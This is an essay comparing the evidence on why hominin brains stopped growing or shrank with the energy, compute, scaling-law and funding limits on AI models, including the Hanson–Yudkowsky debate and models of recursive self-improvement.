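Human brains are no larger than they were 100,000 years ago, and may be smaller. Yudkowsky thought this could mean that the returns to cognition or brain size had levelled off. But brains would also have stopped growing if food had become scarcer, or if mothers couldn't give birth to babies with larger brains.

It isn't clear when human brains stopped growing. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) drew on 14 earlier studies and found two periods of growth, from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago. *Evolution may have capped human brain size to balance energy costs* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports Jeffrey Stibel's newer analysis of about 800 skulls, in which growth slowed about 300,000 years ago and brain size peaked about 100,000 years ago. Both analyses group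 fossils into periods of 100,000 years, so neither can date the end of growth precisely.

*Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, published in 2026, questions whether selection steadily favoured larger brains. It compared the positions of landmarks on the braincases of eight groups of *Homo* and found that random change or stasis fitted the data better than steady selection in one direction. But on the earlier estimate, hominin brains needed only very weak selection to grow as they did, which would be hard to detect in eight groups.

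### Neanderthals and early modern humans

*Human brains have shrunk* (DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues, 2023) gives an average brain size of 1,459 cubic centimetres for 14 Neanderthals who lived less than 115,000 years ago, and 1,458 for 136 *Homo sapiens* from 300,000 to 11,700 years ago. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* uses other samples and gives different averages, with 1,415 for Neanderthals overall, 1,567 for ten mostly late ones and 1,499 for 29 *H. sapiens* from the Upper Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age. An average from 14 skulls could easily be wrong by 100 cubic centimetres, so we can't tell which species had the larger brain.

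Earlier Neanderthals had smaller brains. De Caro (2024), in a commentary on *Human brains have shrunk*, gives an average of 1,306 cubic centimetres for 12 who lived about 174,000 years ago. Neanderthals and modern humans may have reached a similar brain size because they had similar optimal sizes or met the same limit. They also interbred, which could have made their brains more alike.

### Two species with small brains

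Some hominins still had small brains at this time. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa roughly 335,000 to 236,000 years ago and had a brain of 465 to 610 cubic centimetres. *Homo floresiensis*, whose remains are 100,000 to 50,000 years old, had a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres. So hominins could survive with a brain a third the size of a Neanderthal's, at least in some places.

The *H. floresiensis* brain may have shrunk. *Unique Dental Morphology of Homo floresiensis and Its Evolutionary Implications* argues, based on the species' teeth, that it evolved from Javanese *Homo erectus*, whose brain was about twice as large. Halving the brain would have saved roughly 100 kcal a day, which could have been valuable on an island with limited food. Some of the reduction probably came with a smaller body. Other researchers link *H. floresiensis* to earlier African hominins. If they are right,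 its ancestors may never have had large brains.

*Brain structure and function in Homo naledi*, a 2026 study of the inside of a skull, found that the frontal cortex of *H. naledi* had an evolutionarily advanced shape, although the cerebrum was smaller than ours. This suggests that brains could reorganise without growing much, but we can't tell from a skull how well the circuits worked.

### Have human brains shrunk?

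Hawks (2011), in *Selection for smaller brains in Holocene human evolution*, collected published measurements from Europe, China, southern Africa and Australia. In all four regions, brain volume appeared to have fallen by 100 to 150 millilitres over roughly the last 10,000 years. The European data are the most detailed:

| Period | Average volume inside male skulls (ml) |
|---|---|
| Mesolithic (the last European hunter-gatherers) | 1,567 |
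| Neolithic (early farmers) | 1,496 |
| Bronze and Iron Ages | 1,468 |
| Roman period | 1,452 |
| Early Middle Ages | 1,449 |
| Late Middle Ages | 1,418 |
| Modern times | 1,391 |

Bodies also became smaller after the Ice Age, so Hawks calculated how much brains should have shrunk as a result:

change in brain size ÷ change in body size = genetic correlation × (genetic variation in brain size ÷ genetic variation in body size)

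Here, genetic variation means the standard deviation due to genes. With values from living people, the formula gives 4.3 millilitres of brain for each kilogram of body mass. People lost less than 5 kilograms on average, which would account for only about 22 millilitres. To lose 150 millilitres of brain this way, they would have had to lose about 34 kilograms, more than half their body mass. European heights also hardly changed over the last 4,000 to 6,000 years, while brain volume fell by about 100 millilitres.

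Smaller bodies therefore explain little of the fall, but the measurements are uncertain. Most of the European figures are based on measurements of the outside of the skull, with an allowance for average bone thickness. Judging by the conversion used in these data, a one-millimetre error in bone thickness would change the estimated volume by about 60 millilitres. Some of the older samples are also small, with 12 skulls in the southern African sample and 10 to 20 in each Chinese one. Hawks notes that a large series of Nubian skulls from about 3,400 to 600 years ago shows no clear trend.

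DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, tried to date the decrease using 985 skulls of apes and hominins from the last 10 million years. They used change-point analysis, which fits connected straight lines to the data and estimates when the slope changes. The analysis put the start of the shrinkage at about 3,000 years ago, with a 95% confidence interval of 1,000 to 5,000 years ago. At the estimated rate, brains would have lost 11% of their volume since then.

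Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, objected that only 23 of the skulls were between 5,000 and 1,000 years old, from places as far apart as England, Mali and China. More than half of the skulls were in the most recent category, dated to 100 years ago, including 165 from Australian hunter-gatherers and 307 from a collection of mixed and partly unknown origin. Differences between populations could therefore look like a change over time.

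Villmoare and Grabowski then averaged the *H. sapiens* skulls within each century so that recent skulls would not dominate the result. They found no significant change in slope over the last 300,000 years (p = 0.74) or the last 30,000 (p = 0.26), and concluded that brain size had been remarkably stable. Their criticism of the 3,000-year date is convincing, but their evidence for stability is weaker. Averaging gives a century with one skull as much weight as a century with hundreds, which makes a real change harder to detect. They also tested for a change in slope, and brains could be smaller today than in the Ice Age without a detectable change in slope.

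In their 2023 reply, DeSilva and colleagues removed the disputed collection and added some skulls from the poorly covered period. They also compared Ice Age and modern brains directly. Their modern average, weighted by each continent's population, is about 1,330 cubic centimetres, 9% below the Ice Age average of 1,458.

Men have larger brains on average, so too many men among the older skulls would create a false decline in this comparison. De Caro estimates that 25 skulls from one Algerian site came from about 20 men and 5 women. Removing these skulls lowers the average for 11,700 to 5,000 years ago from 1,481 to 1,446 cubic centimetres. The average for the following period, up to 100 years ago, is 1,389, still significantly above De Caro's modern average of 1,341.

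De Caro concludes that brains have been shrinking gradually since *H. sapiens* appeared 300,000 years ago. But the oldest group of skulls in the analysis spans 300,000 to 23,400 years ago and has an average age of only 60,000 years, so it can't show what happened in the first 200,000 years. The fitted formula also puts most of the decline in the last 10,000 years, with a loss of about 73 cubic centimetres between 300,000 and 10,000 years ago and about 99 between 10,000 and 100 years ago.

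Researchers still disagree about whether human brains shrank. In Live Science's *If humans are getting smarter, why are our brains shrinking?*, Villmoare says he sees no evidence of meaningful change, while Hawks says that brains shrank in some populations and that the data include too many men of European ancestry. Brains probably shrank somewhat in several regions after the Ice Age, but the evidence for a worldwide decline is weaker, and the evidence that it began 3,000 years ago is weaker still.

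### Genes or childhood conditions?

Hawks also told Live Science that brains have grown again over the last 150 years in industrialising countries, probably mostly because of better nutrition. That is about six generations, too few for selection to have had much effect. Worse conditions could likewise have shrunk brains earlier, since early farmers often had poor diets and more infectious disease.

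In 2011, Hawks thought genes explained most of the decline, partly because brain size is highly heritable. But heritability measures how far genes explain the differences between people in the same population, so it can't show why people in one period had larger brains than people in another. Height is also highly heritable, yet it has risen quickly where children's diets have improved. Any part of the decline that came from poor childhood conditions isn't evidence that larger brains no longer brought enough benefit to justify the energy and resources they used.

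Very weak selection could still have caused the decline. European brain volumes fell by 7% over about 5,000 years, or 200 generations. By the same method as the earlier estimate for brain growth, this would have happened if people with brains 10% larger than average had 0.7% fewer children than average, or about one fewer in 140.

### What could have favoured smaller brains?

If the benefits of a larger brain merely levelled off, brains should have stopped growing but not shrunk. For selection to shrink them, brain tissue must have become a greater burden, thinking less valuable, or the brain so efficient that it needed less tissue.

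Food shortages would have made large brains harder to sustain. On the oxygen estimate, a brain 130 cubic centimetres smaller uses about 30 kcal less a day. Hawks notes that early farmers' food was often low in protein and that the supply was unreliable. If their diet explains the decline, brains should have begun to shrink in each region when people there took up farming. But male skull volumes in Australia fell from 1,405 to 1,272 millilitres among people who remained hunter-gatherers. Farming therefore can't be the whole explanation, although this comparison uses only 42 skulls.

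Climate may also have mattered. *Climate Change Influences Brain Size in Humans* (2023) compared 298 *Homo* specimens from the last 50,000 years with climate records and found smaller brains in warmer periods. Stibel suggests that large brains are a greater burden in warm climates because they produce heat. However, diets, body size and ways of life changed at about the same time as the climate warmed, so the effect of climate is hard to isolate. Stibel also told Live Science that large brains could increase the risk of starvation when food was scarce, as in an ice age. That doesn't fit well with the finding that brains were larger in colder periods.

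DeSilva and colleagues proposed that people no longer needed such large brains once they could rely on other people's knowledge. They compare human societies with ant colonies, which can make good decisions although each ant has a tiny brain. If so, brains should have shrunk as specialised work and large societies developed in each region. Australia is again a difficulty, because brains seem to have shrunk there without large, specialised societies. The comparison with ants is also limited. Most worker ants don't reproduce, so selection can favour a colony of simple workers, but a person with poorer judgement than their neighbours may have fewer children. Shared knowledge could even favour larger brains, as in Muthukrishna's model, by giving each person more to learn.

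*Shrunken Social Brains?* points out that life in a reliable group could have shrunk brains in two ways. Brain activity could have become simpler because the group demanded less of each person, or it could have stayed just as complex with less tissue. We can't tell from skull sizes which happened.

Human brains may also have shrunk because people became tamer. Domestic animals often have smaller brains than their wild relatives, and some researchers think humans domesticated themselves by removing very aggressive people from the group. DeSilva and colleagues reject this explanation because the process supposedly began at least 80,000 years ago, long before the date they give for the decline. If brains began shrinking earlier, their objection is weaker. The timing in dogs doesn't settle how quickly domestication shrinks a brain. Dogs were domestic more than 20,000 years ago, and Cucchi, Elleboudt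 and colleagues (2026), in *Brain size reduction in dogs was already established*, found that dog brains had already shrunk by 5,000 years ago.

Brains could also have shrunk because they became more efficient. *Cross-Modality Information Transfer*, a 2018 paper on cave art and language, suggests that symbolic thought let people process only the essential parts of what they perceived, so they needed less brain tissue. In the earlier efficiency formula, better algorithms shrink the brain only if s is above 1. If s were 2, a 9% smaller brain would require a 21% gain in efficiency, and it would do 10% more cognitive work. However, people were making ornaments and cave art tens of thousands of years before most of the reported decline, which is difficult for this explanation to account for.

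González-Forero and Gómez-Robles also find a late decline in their model's *H. sapiens* brain, but it is only about 20 grams and occurs about 180,000 years ago. That is too small and too early to explain a fall of more than 100 cubic centimetres since the Ice Age. To compare the other explanations properly, researchers would need many well-dated skulls from single regions and evidence of diet, body size and the arrival of farming and specialised work.

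### Limits set by birth

In the traditional account, birth may limit brain size because walking upright requires a narrow pelvis, and the baby's head has to fit through it. Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues (2012), in *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality*, argue instead that birth happens when the mother can no longer meet the fetus's growing energy needs. Late in pregnancy, she uses about twice her normal resting energy, which they think is close to the most she can sustain.

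They also calculated that a birth canal only about 3 centimetres wider would allow human babies to be born with the same share of their adult brain size as chimpanzees. They found little evidence that wider hips make walking less efficient. But wider hips could have other drawbacks, such as weaker support for the pelvic organs. The energy explanation also has a weakness. Mothers use even more energy when breastfeeding, so pregnancy may not take them to their limit.

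The two accounts make different predictions:

| Change | If pelvic width sets the limit | If the mother's energy sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The mother has a wider pelvis | Larger babies or longer pregnancies can evolve | Little change |
| The mother can supply more energy | Births become more difficult | Babies are larger or pregnancies last longer |
| Caesareans are safe for many generations | Newborn heads become larger or hips narrower | Little change |

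Researchers could compare the two explanations by measuring pelvic width, energy use, length of pregnancy and newborn head size in the same women. They would need to adjust for the mother's overall size, because larger women tend to have wider hips and more energy to spare. Both limits could apply at once.

Neither account easily explains why adult brains stopped growing. Most of the brain's growth happens after birth, when the head has already passed through the pelvis and the placenta no longer supplies energy. Mahon puts a human newborn's brain at about 400 cubic centimetres. A Neanderthal newborn from Mezmaiskaya Cave in Russia had a brain of about the same size, yet adult Neanderthals probably had larger brains than people today. So a similar size at birth can lead to a larger adult brain if the child grows faster or for longer. Birth could still limit adult size if more growth afterwards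 took too much energy or other resources, but then the resources needed in childhood would be part of the limit. A fixed limit at birth also can't explain why brains would shrink.

### Selection on cognition

Ancient DNA lets researchers study selection on cognition without relying on skull size. In *Pervasive findings of directional selection*, Akbari and colleagues (2024) analysed DNA from 8,433 people who lived in western Eurasia over the last 14,000 years and 6,510 living people. Genetic variants now linked to higher intelligence scores, more years of schooling and higher household income had become more common, and the increase was larger than expected from migration or chance.

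The variants may have spread for a reason other than selection for intelligence. Researchers identified them in modern industrial societies, and many also affect health, personality or the risk of mental illness. Nobody in the Neolithic went to school, so a variant that now helps people stay in education must have spread because of some other effect. Variants can also appear to affect schooling only because they are more common in families or populations with better opportunities. The results cover only western Eurasia, and the variants explain only a small part of the differences between living people.

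If selection did favour better thinking in that region, then better thinking still improved fitness there, even if brains were shrinking. Genetic variants linked to higher test scores tend to go with slightly larger brains, so any shrinkage must have had another cause, possibly higher energy demands or greater efficiency.

A smaller brain doesn't have to mean lower intelligence. Even if the weak correlation between brain size and IQ among living people also applied to changes over time, a 9% smaller brain would predict an IQ score less than three points lower. Scores rose by much more than that during the twentieth century. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* notes that brains shrank by about 10% over a period when technology and culture advanced greatly. Those advances are poor evidence about individual ability, though, because knowledge also builds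 up from one generation to the next.

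## Do the same costs limit artificial minds?

Several of the costs that limited hominin brains have no equivalent in computers. An artificial neural network doesn't have to fit inside a skull or pass through a pelvis, and its developers can supply it with far more energy than the few hundred kilocalories a day that a brain uses. Other costs take a different form in machines, which also have some that brains never had.

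| Limit on brains | Equivalent in machines |
|---|---|
| Skull size and birth | None |
| Food | Electricity, with no fixed ceiling |
| Heat | Heat from chips, which cooling systems must remove |
| Signal delay | Delay between chips and between buildings |
| A long childhood | Training, which serves every copy of a model |
| None | Money from investors or customers |
| None | A limited supply of chips |

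### Energy, delay and upkeep

Energy limits a single machine much less than it limits an animal, and it becomes a serious constraint mainly because people run so much AI. A human brain uses about 370 kcal a day, or 430 watt-hours, by the oxygen estimate. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a preprint on the physics and economics of AI, puts the electricity needed to generate one token, a short piece of text, at 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours. The energy a brain uses in a day would generate 215,000 to 4.3 million tokens, about as much text as two to 40 novels. This comparison can't show which is more efficient, because it leaves out the energy used in training and a brain does much more than write.

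Signals travel much faster in machines than in brains, but delay can matter more because processors also work much faster than neurons. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so it crosses a 100-metre building in half a microsecond. The signal in the earlier example took 13.7 milliseconds to cross a human-sized brain, about 27,000 times as long. But a processor running at 2 gigahertz completes 1,000 cycles in half a microsecond, while a neuron that fires 100 times a second fires only once or twice in 13.7 milliseconds. If distant chips have to exchange results at every step, they will spend most of their time waiting. Packing them closer together reduces the delay but makes it harder to remove their heat.

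Training an AI resembles childhood, except that it needs to happen only once. Yudkowsky points out that every human scientist needs many years of schooling, whereas a developer can copy a trained AI. If training costs $200 million, it adds 20 cents to the cost of each use over a billion uses, but only 0.2 cents over 100 billion. A developer that can put more copies to work can therefore afford to spend more on training.

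Running costs don't shrink in this way. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses the rule of thumb that a model's size grows with the square root of the computing power used to train it, and that the computing needed to run it grows in proportion to its size. A model trained with 100 times as much computing would then be ten times as large and need ten times as much computing for every token. So a larger artificial mind, like a larger brain, needs more energy to run, and its extra ability has to justify that energy each time someone uses the model.

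Developers also depend on chip factories. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses by an organisation that tracks trends in AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes two and a half years. A single developer can grow faster than the industry as a whole by buying a larger share of the chips.

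### Larger minds or more minds?

Yudkowsky compares a self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor. In a reactor, each neutron produces an average of k new neutrons, and the reaction dies out if k is below 1. In a self-improving AI, k would be the amount of further improvement that each improvement makes possible. He describes a "fizzle" if k is below 1, steady growth if it is slightly above 1, and an "explosion" if it is well above 1.

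The argument for a fizzle is that returns grow only with the logarithm of effort. A million units of work might then bring six units of improvement. Adding those six to the original million would raise the improvement only to 6.000003 units, so reinvesting the gains would achieve almost nothing.

Yudkowsky argues that gains in intelligence have not required exponential growth in computing power. Part of his evidence is that hominin brains grew three- or fourfold, not a hundredfold, and that John von Neumann's brain was not visibly much larger than average. This is a reasonable objection to the view that better thinking always takes vastly more hardware. But he believes that most of the hominin gain came from better algorithms, so it is weak evidence about the effect of adding hardware to a fixed design, and he admits that he knows relatively little about the returns to size.

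The economist Robin Hanson expects growth to come mainly from more minds and faster ones. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects arguments the two began exchanging in 2008. Hanson imagines that companies learn to copy human brains into software. They quickly find ways to run the copies more cheaply, then run huge numbers of them at high speed, and the whole economy grows faster. He thinks companies would also try to expand and reorganise these minds, but that this would become very hard after some early successes. In his simplest economic models, labour is a single quantity that combines the number of workers with their hours, speed and training.

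Yudkowsky objects that a hundred times as many workers can't replace a hundred times as many years, because many discoveries depend on earlier ones. He also describes a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. The crowd played far better than its best individual members could have, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading his opponents' online discussions, which makes the game much weaker evidence.

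The game is also a poor guide to groups of AIs. Yudkowsky notes that the players couldn't copy chess skill from one another, whereas AIs could. That would make AI groups more effective than human ones, which supports Hanson's case for numbers. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, however, the economist Phil Trammell suggests that a single mind two or three times as large might avoid some of the loss that comes from dividing a big project among people who each understand only a small part of it.

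Some economic models treat size and number as interchangeable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses this formula for the research labour that AI supplies:

effective researchers = computing used to run AI × capability^γ

If γ is 2, doubling capability is worth as much as quadrupling the computing. In this formula, enough weak AIs can replace a strong one whatever the value of γ.

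Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, rejects that assumption. It would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks that are all needed. An AI that can't do some of them gains little by doing more of the others, so extra copies eventually stop helping. But making an AI capable of more tasks also achieves little without enough computing power to run it on all of them. If he is right, neither Hanson's larger numbers nor Yudkowsky's better minds can keep advancing research without the other.

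### Was human success a one-time gain?

Hanson also doubts that human success shows how much a better brain can achieve. He thinks the key human advantage was culture, which helps a species little until it can pass on enough of what it learns, and then helps a great deal. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reports his view that language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain rather than a clearly different design.

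Yudkowsky sets out a fuller version of this argument before answering it. Humans are more numerous than chimpanzees, share knowledge far better and can grasp abstractions such as algebra. If these advantages explain most of the difference between the two species, and a species can gain them only once, a larger artificial brain probably wouldn't surpass humans by as much as humans surpassed chimpanzees.

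He replies that humans may have just crossed these thresholds. People still exchange ideas through slow speech and writing, while AIs could transfer whole skills. Many people never manage to understand linear algebra, so human understanding is not fully general either. He also asks why the printing press seems to have brought greater returns than speech or writing, if the main gain came when people first began to share knowledge.

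However, he concedes that the first small improvement in sharing knowledge might bring most of the benefit. A simple model, which is not his, shows how the opposite could be true. Each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and inherits a fixed share of everything the previous generation knew. Total knowledge eventually settles at:

1 ÷ (1 − share inherited)

Knowledge per person reaches 2 units if each generation inherits half, 10 if it inherits 90% and 100 if it inherits 99%. But people can learn only so much in a lifetime, so their knowledge would stop growing long before this formula predicts. Machines with more memory might get further.

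Language models begin with much of human culture because developers train them on text people have written, so they can gain from first access to it only once. Progress can still continue after a one-time gain. From about September 2024, researchers developed "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that these models made a single jump in performance and also improved two to three times as fast as other models. One of its four measures showed no acceleration, and several other things about the models changed at the same time, so reasoning may not explain all of the improvement.

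### Did evolution stop where returns ran out?

Some people think evolution stopped increasing human intelligence at the point where more of it brought no further benefit. Others reply that the calories a brain needs and the size of the birth canal limited it, and that machines have neither limit.

Selection may also have stopped well short of the intelligence that would have been best for the group, because a clever hominin had to fuel a larger brain while everyone nearby could copy its inventions. An AI developer can charge other people for what its models produce, so it may keep more of the benefit. Evolution may have had too little time to raise intelligence further, too. Language probably made intelligence more valuable, but by one estimate people have had it for only 50,000 to 150,000 years, or 2,000 to 6,000 generations.

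These replies are good reasons not to treat the human brain as a general maximum, but they don't show how quickly returns diminish beyond it. Experiments on machines are more useful for that, because researchers can enlarge a network while keeping its design fixed.

### How a scaling law works

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles note that adding connections has been key to improving artificial networks of a given design. Performance tends to improve in a regular way as developers use larger networks and more computing, a pattern known as a scaling law. In its simplest form, error falls as a power of the computing used in training:

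error = starting error × (computing ÷ starting computing)^−a

Take an invented case in which a is 0.1, the starting error is 10% and the first model costs $10 million:

| Training cost | Error | Extra cost per percentage point of error removed | Steps with a 50% chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10.0% | – | 6.6 |
| $100 million | 7.9% | $44 million | 8.4 |
| $1 billion | 6.3% | $550 million | 10.6 |
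| $10 billion | 5.0% | $6.9 billion | 13.5 |

Each tenfold increase in computing removes about a fifth of the remaining error, and halving the error takes 1,024 times as much computing. With each tenfold increase, the cost of removing one percentage point of error rises nearly 13-fold. Although returns diminish strongly, when a developer should stop depends on how much lower error is worth. The second model is worth training if removing a point of error is worth more than $44 million, and the third only if it is worth more than $550 million.

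A point of error can also become more valuable as errors become rarer. An AI that goes wrong in 1% of steps has about a 90% chance of completing ten steps correctly. If it goes wrong in 0.1% of steps, it can complete 100 with the same reliability. Error has fallen by less than one percentage point, but the AI can now do tasks ten times as long. In the table, each tenfold increase in computing lengthens the tasks by only about 27%, so customers would have to value longer tasks very highly to justify the cost. (The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the AI can't correct them.)

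Gundlach and colleagues cite evidence that test scores rise logistically with the logarithm of computing, so each tenfold increase in computing multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. If the odds triple each time, a score of 10% rises to 25%, then 50%, 75% and 90%. The gains grow at first, then shrink as the score approaches 100%. When scores flatten, the test may have become too easy to reveal further progress.

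### Training compute and capability

To compare models over a wider range, Epoch AI combines the results of many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* draws on Epoch's work for an estimate that implies a gain of about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute (the computing used to train a model), or about 4.5 points for each doubling. In September 2026, Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Astra's four-point lead over Sol corresponds to a little less than a doubling of training compute, though OpenAI may have achieved it in other ways.

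If developers increased training compute by a factor of 2.5 each year, in line with chip sales, scores on the index would rise by about six points a year. The return is logarithmic, so each equal gain requires a larger increase in compute than the last. But the index has no natural unit, so six points might be worth little to customers or a great deal, depending on what new things the models can do.

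The largest models haven't always been the best. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025, used about ten times as much computing as GPT-4 in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* used eight of Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how much additional pre-training normally improves a model, and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as expected. More pre-training still improved models, but researchers had found other ways to improve them that took less computing.

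Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models before GPT-5 was about 100 times as large as the one before. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet outperformed it on many useful tasks, such as coding.

Epoch attributes this to post-training, in which a model that can already predict text learns to solve problems. For illustration, it supposes that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million in pre-training and $2 million in post-training. With the new reasoning techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could have achieved similar performance after only $20 million of pre-training, cutting the total by almost 90%. The tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between tests.

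In 2025, Epoch expected the saving to be temporary. Post-training was cheap to expand because it had started at around 1% of pre-training. By one estimate, it was growing tenfold every four months and would match pre-training within eight months at that rate. After that, expanding it would cost as much as expanding pre-training.

Epoch also found that most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's view that large gains don't require exponential growth in computing, but only if we count just the final training run. Developers also need computing for experiments to decide what to train. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, relying on media reports, concludes that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments. Epoch thinks that GPT-5 probably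 took more computing to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) reports that models trained with more compute tend to be more accurate, but it leaves out many of the best models because it lacks compute estimates for them. If those models did unusually well for their size, the true relationship could be weaker than it appears.

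The gains from better algorithms may depend on more computing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) concludes that most of the measured progress in algorithms between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes, the switch to transformers (the network design behind modern language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. Both save proportionally more computing in larger models, and the computing budgets of notable models were growing about fourfold a year. With small budgets, the same changes would have brought much less progress. The conclusion depends on extrapolating from experiments, but if it holds, better algorithms cannot simply replace hardware. In hominins, too, a larger brain could have made better algorithms more valuable.

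Whether efficiency gains depend on scale also matters for machines that improve their own software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that, at any scale, doubling an algorithm's efficiency raises capability as much as doubling its training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measured how much the compute needed for a given capability fell and how much the capability achieved with a given amount of compute rose, but had too little data to test whether progress depends on scale.

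### Cheaper answers and costlier models

Among the AI models that offered the best performance for their price, the price of achieving a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell five- to tenfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this by combining test results with prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to work out the cost of running each test. The programming result is the least certain because it comes from only 19 models.

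Part of the fall in prices may come from competition, which can force companies to accept lower profit margins. To estimate how much came from better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which should sell for close to what they cost to run because anyone can run them. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found an improvement of about threefold a year.

Meanwhile, the price of running the most capable models rose between three- and 18-fold a year, as the models grew larger and generated more text while reasoning. One of the most expensive runs, of OpenAI's o3 on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI, cost about $3,000 per task. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the science test constant, scores improved only about half as fast, which suggests that much of the recent progress on it came from higher spending. Spending mattered much less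 in mathematics and programming, where the models' reasoning itself improved.

These two trends are compatible because the best available performance keeps improving, so staying at the top costs more even though last year's performance now costs far less. The biological equivalent would be a fall in the energy needed to run an *Australopithecus* brain while hominins kept evolving larger brains.

Electricity use seems to follow the same pattern. *Photons = Tokens* claims that each tenfold fall in the cost of generating text expands the market by more than tenfold, so total energy use rises even as energy per token falls, which would be a rebound effect. The claim is plausible, but prices can fall without energy savings, and demand also rises because models improve. Similarly, Epoch's figures show that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while the computing capacity behind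 it grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing did about 1.8 times as much agent work, yet developers still added more units. As with hominin brains, we can't tell from these figures how much greater efficiency contributed to the growth.

The preprint also cites estimates that running trained models took 60 to 70% of AI's electricity in 2024, up from about a third in 2023. An increase that large in one year may partly reflect different estimation methods. If the 2024 figure is roughly right, running models used more electricity that year than training them.

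### Can AI research pay for more AI research?

An AI can be worth its cost without earning money if it helps develop a better AI. Tadepalli examines whether using AI to improve AI could keep accelerating progress with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. The main obstacle is that ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last.

He estimates two returns. The efficiency return is the number of times the supply of automated research labour doubles when total past research doubles. The capability return is the number of times the research ceiling doubles over the same period. This ceiling is the most research that could be done with unlimited automated labour, and it depends on how many tasks AI can do. If a return is above 1, the labour supply or the ceiling grows faster than the amount of research needed for the next doubling. Progress accelerates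 indefinitely only if both returns are above 1.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The capability estimate relies on the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The evaluator METR has found that this length doubles every four to seven months. The central estimates for capability and efficiency are both above 1, though the efficiency estimate is only just above it. Tadepalli ran simulations that allowed for uncertainty in every input, and self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of them. That share rose from zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

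The 49% is therefore best read as a sign that nobody knows. It also depends on a model that counts the computing used to run AI researchers but not the computing used for training and experiments. Since experiments took most of OpenAI's computing in 2024, automated researchers might produce ideas much faster than they could test them, which would make self-sustaining acceleration less likely. In reality, though, the number of chips is not fixed, so progress can continue even if software improvements alone can't sustain acceleration.

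AI developers already use AI heavily in their own research. Epoch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Growth at that rate would multiply use about 4,000-fold in a year, so it can't last long. The figure also doesn't measure how much useful research the researchers get from the agents.

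### Revenue, profit and investors

AI developers have to pay for chips and electricity. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development, including both experiments and final training runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. These figures are unaudited and rest on projections reported by the news site The Information. They show that OpenAI could raise or earn enough to spend more, but not that its earlier spending had paid for itself.

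Revenue doesn't show that either, because it is the money a company receives before subtracting its costs. A hypothetical developer might sell $10 billion of access to its models in a year and spend $6 billion running them for customers, leaving $4 billion. If it spends $9 billion on research and new models, it loses $5 billion, which investors have to cover. Returns have paid for less than half of its growth, even though its revenue is larger than its research budget.

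AI investors resemble parents who feed a young animal until its brain can help it find food. Their support can be sensible even if it lasts for years, but it is evidence of the returns they expect, not of profits the models have already made. Hanson warned that few investors tolerate a decade of losses, so an AI project could run out of money before it became profitable.

Falling prices for AI performance make it harder for developers to recover their costs. If a model earns $1 billion in its first year and the price of the same performance then falls five- to tenfold, the same amount of use brings in only $100 million to $200 million in the second year. According to Epoch's review of 2025, frontier abilities also tend to become widely available in less than a year, because open models catch up. A developer therefore has to earn back most of its training costs quickly, or sell far more as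 prices fall. Hominins faced a similar problem when high mortality left them few years to benefit from a large brain.

If artificial intelligence earns enough to fund its own growth, a developer should be able to keep increasing its research spending out of profits, without new money from investors. Fast-growing sales alone don't show this, since a company can sell more every year and still lose more on each new generation of models.
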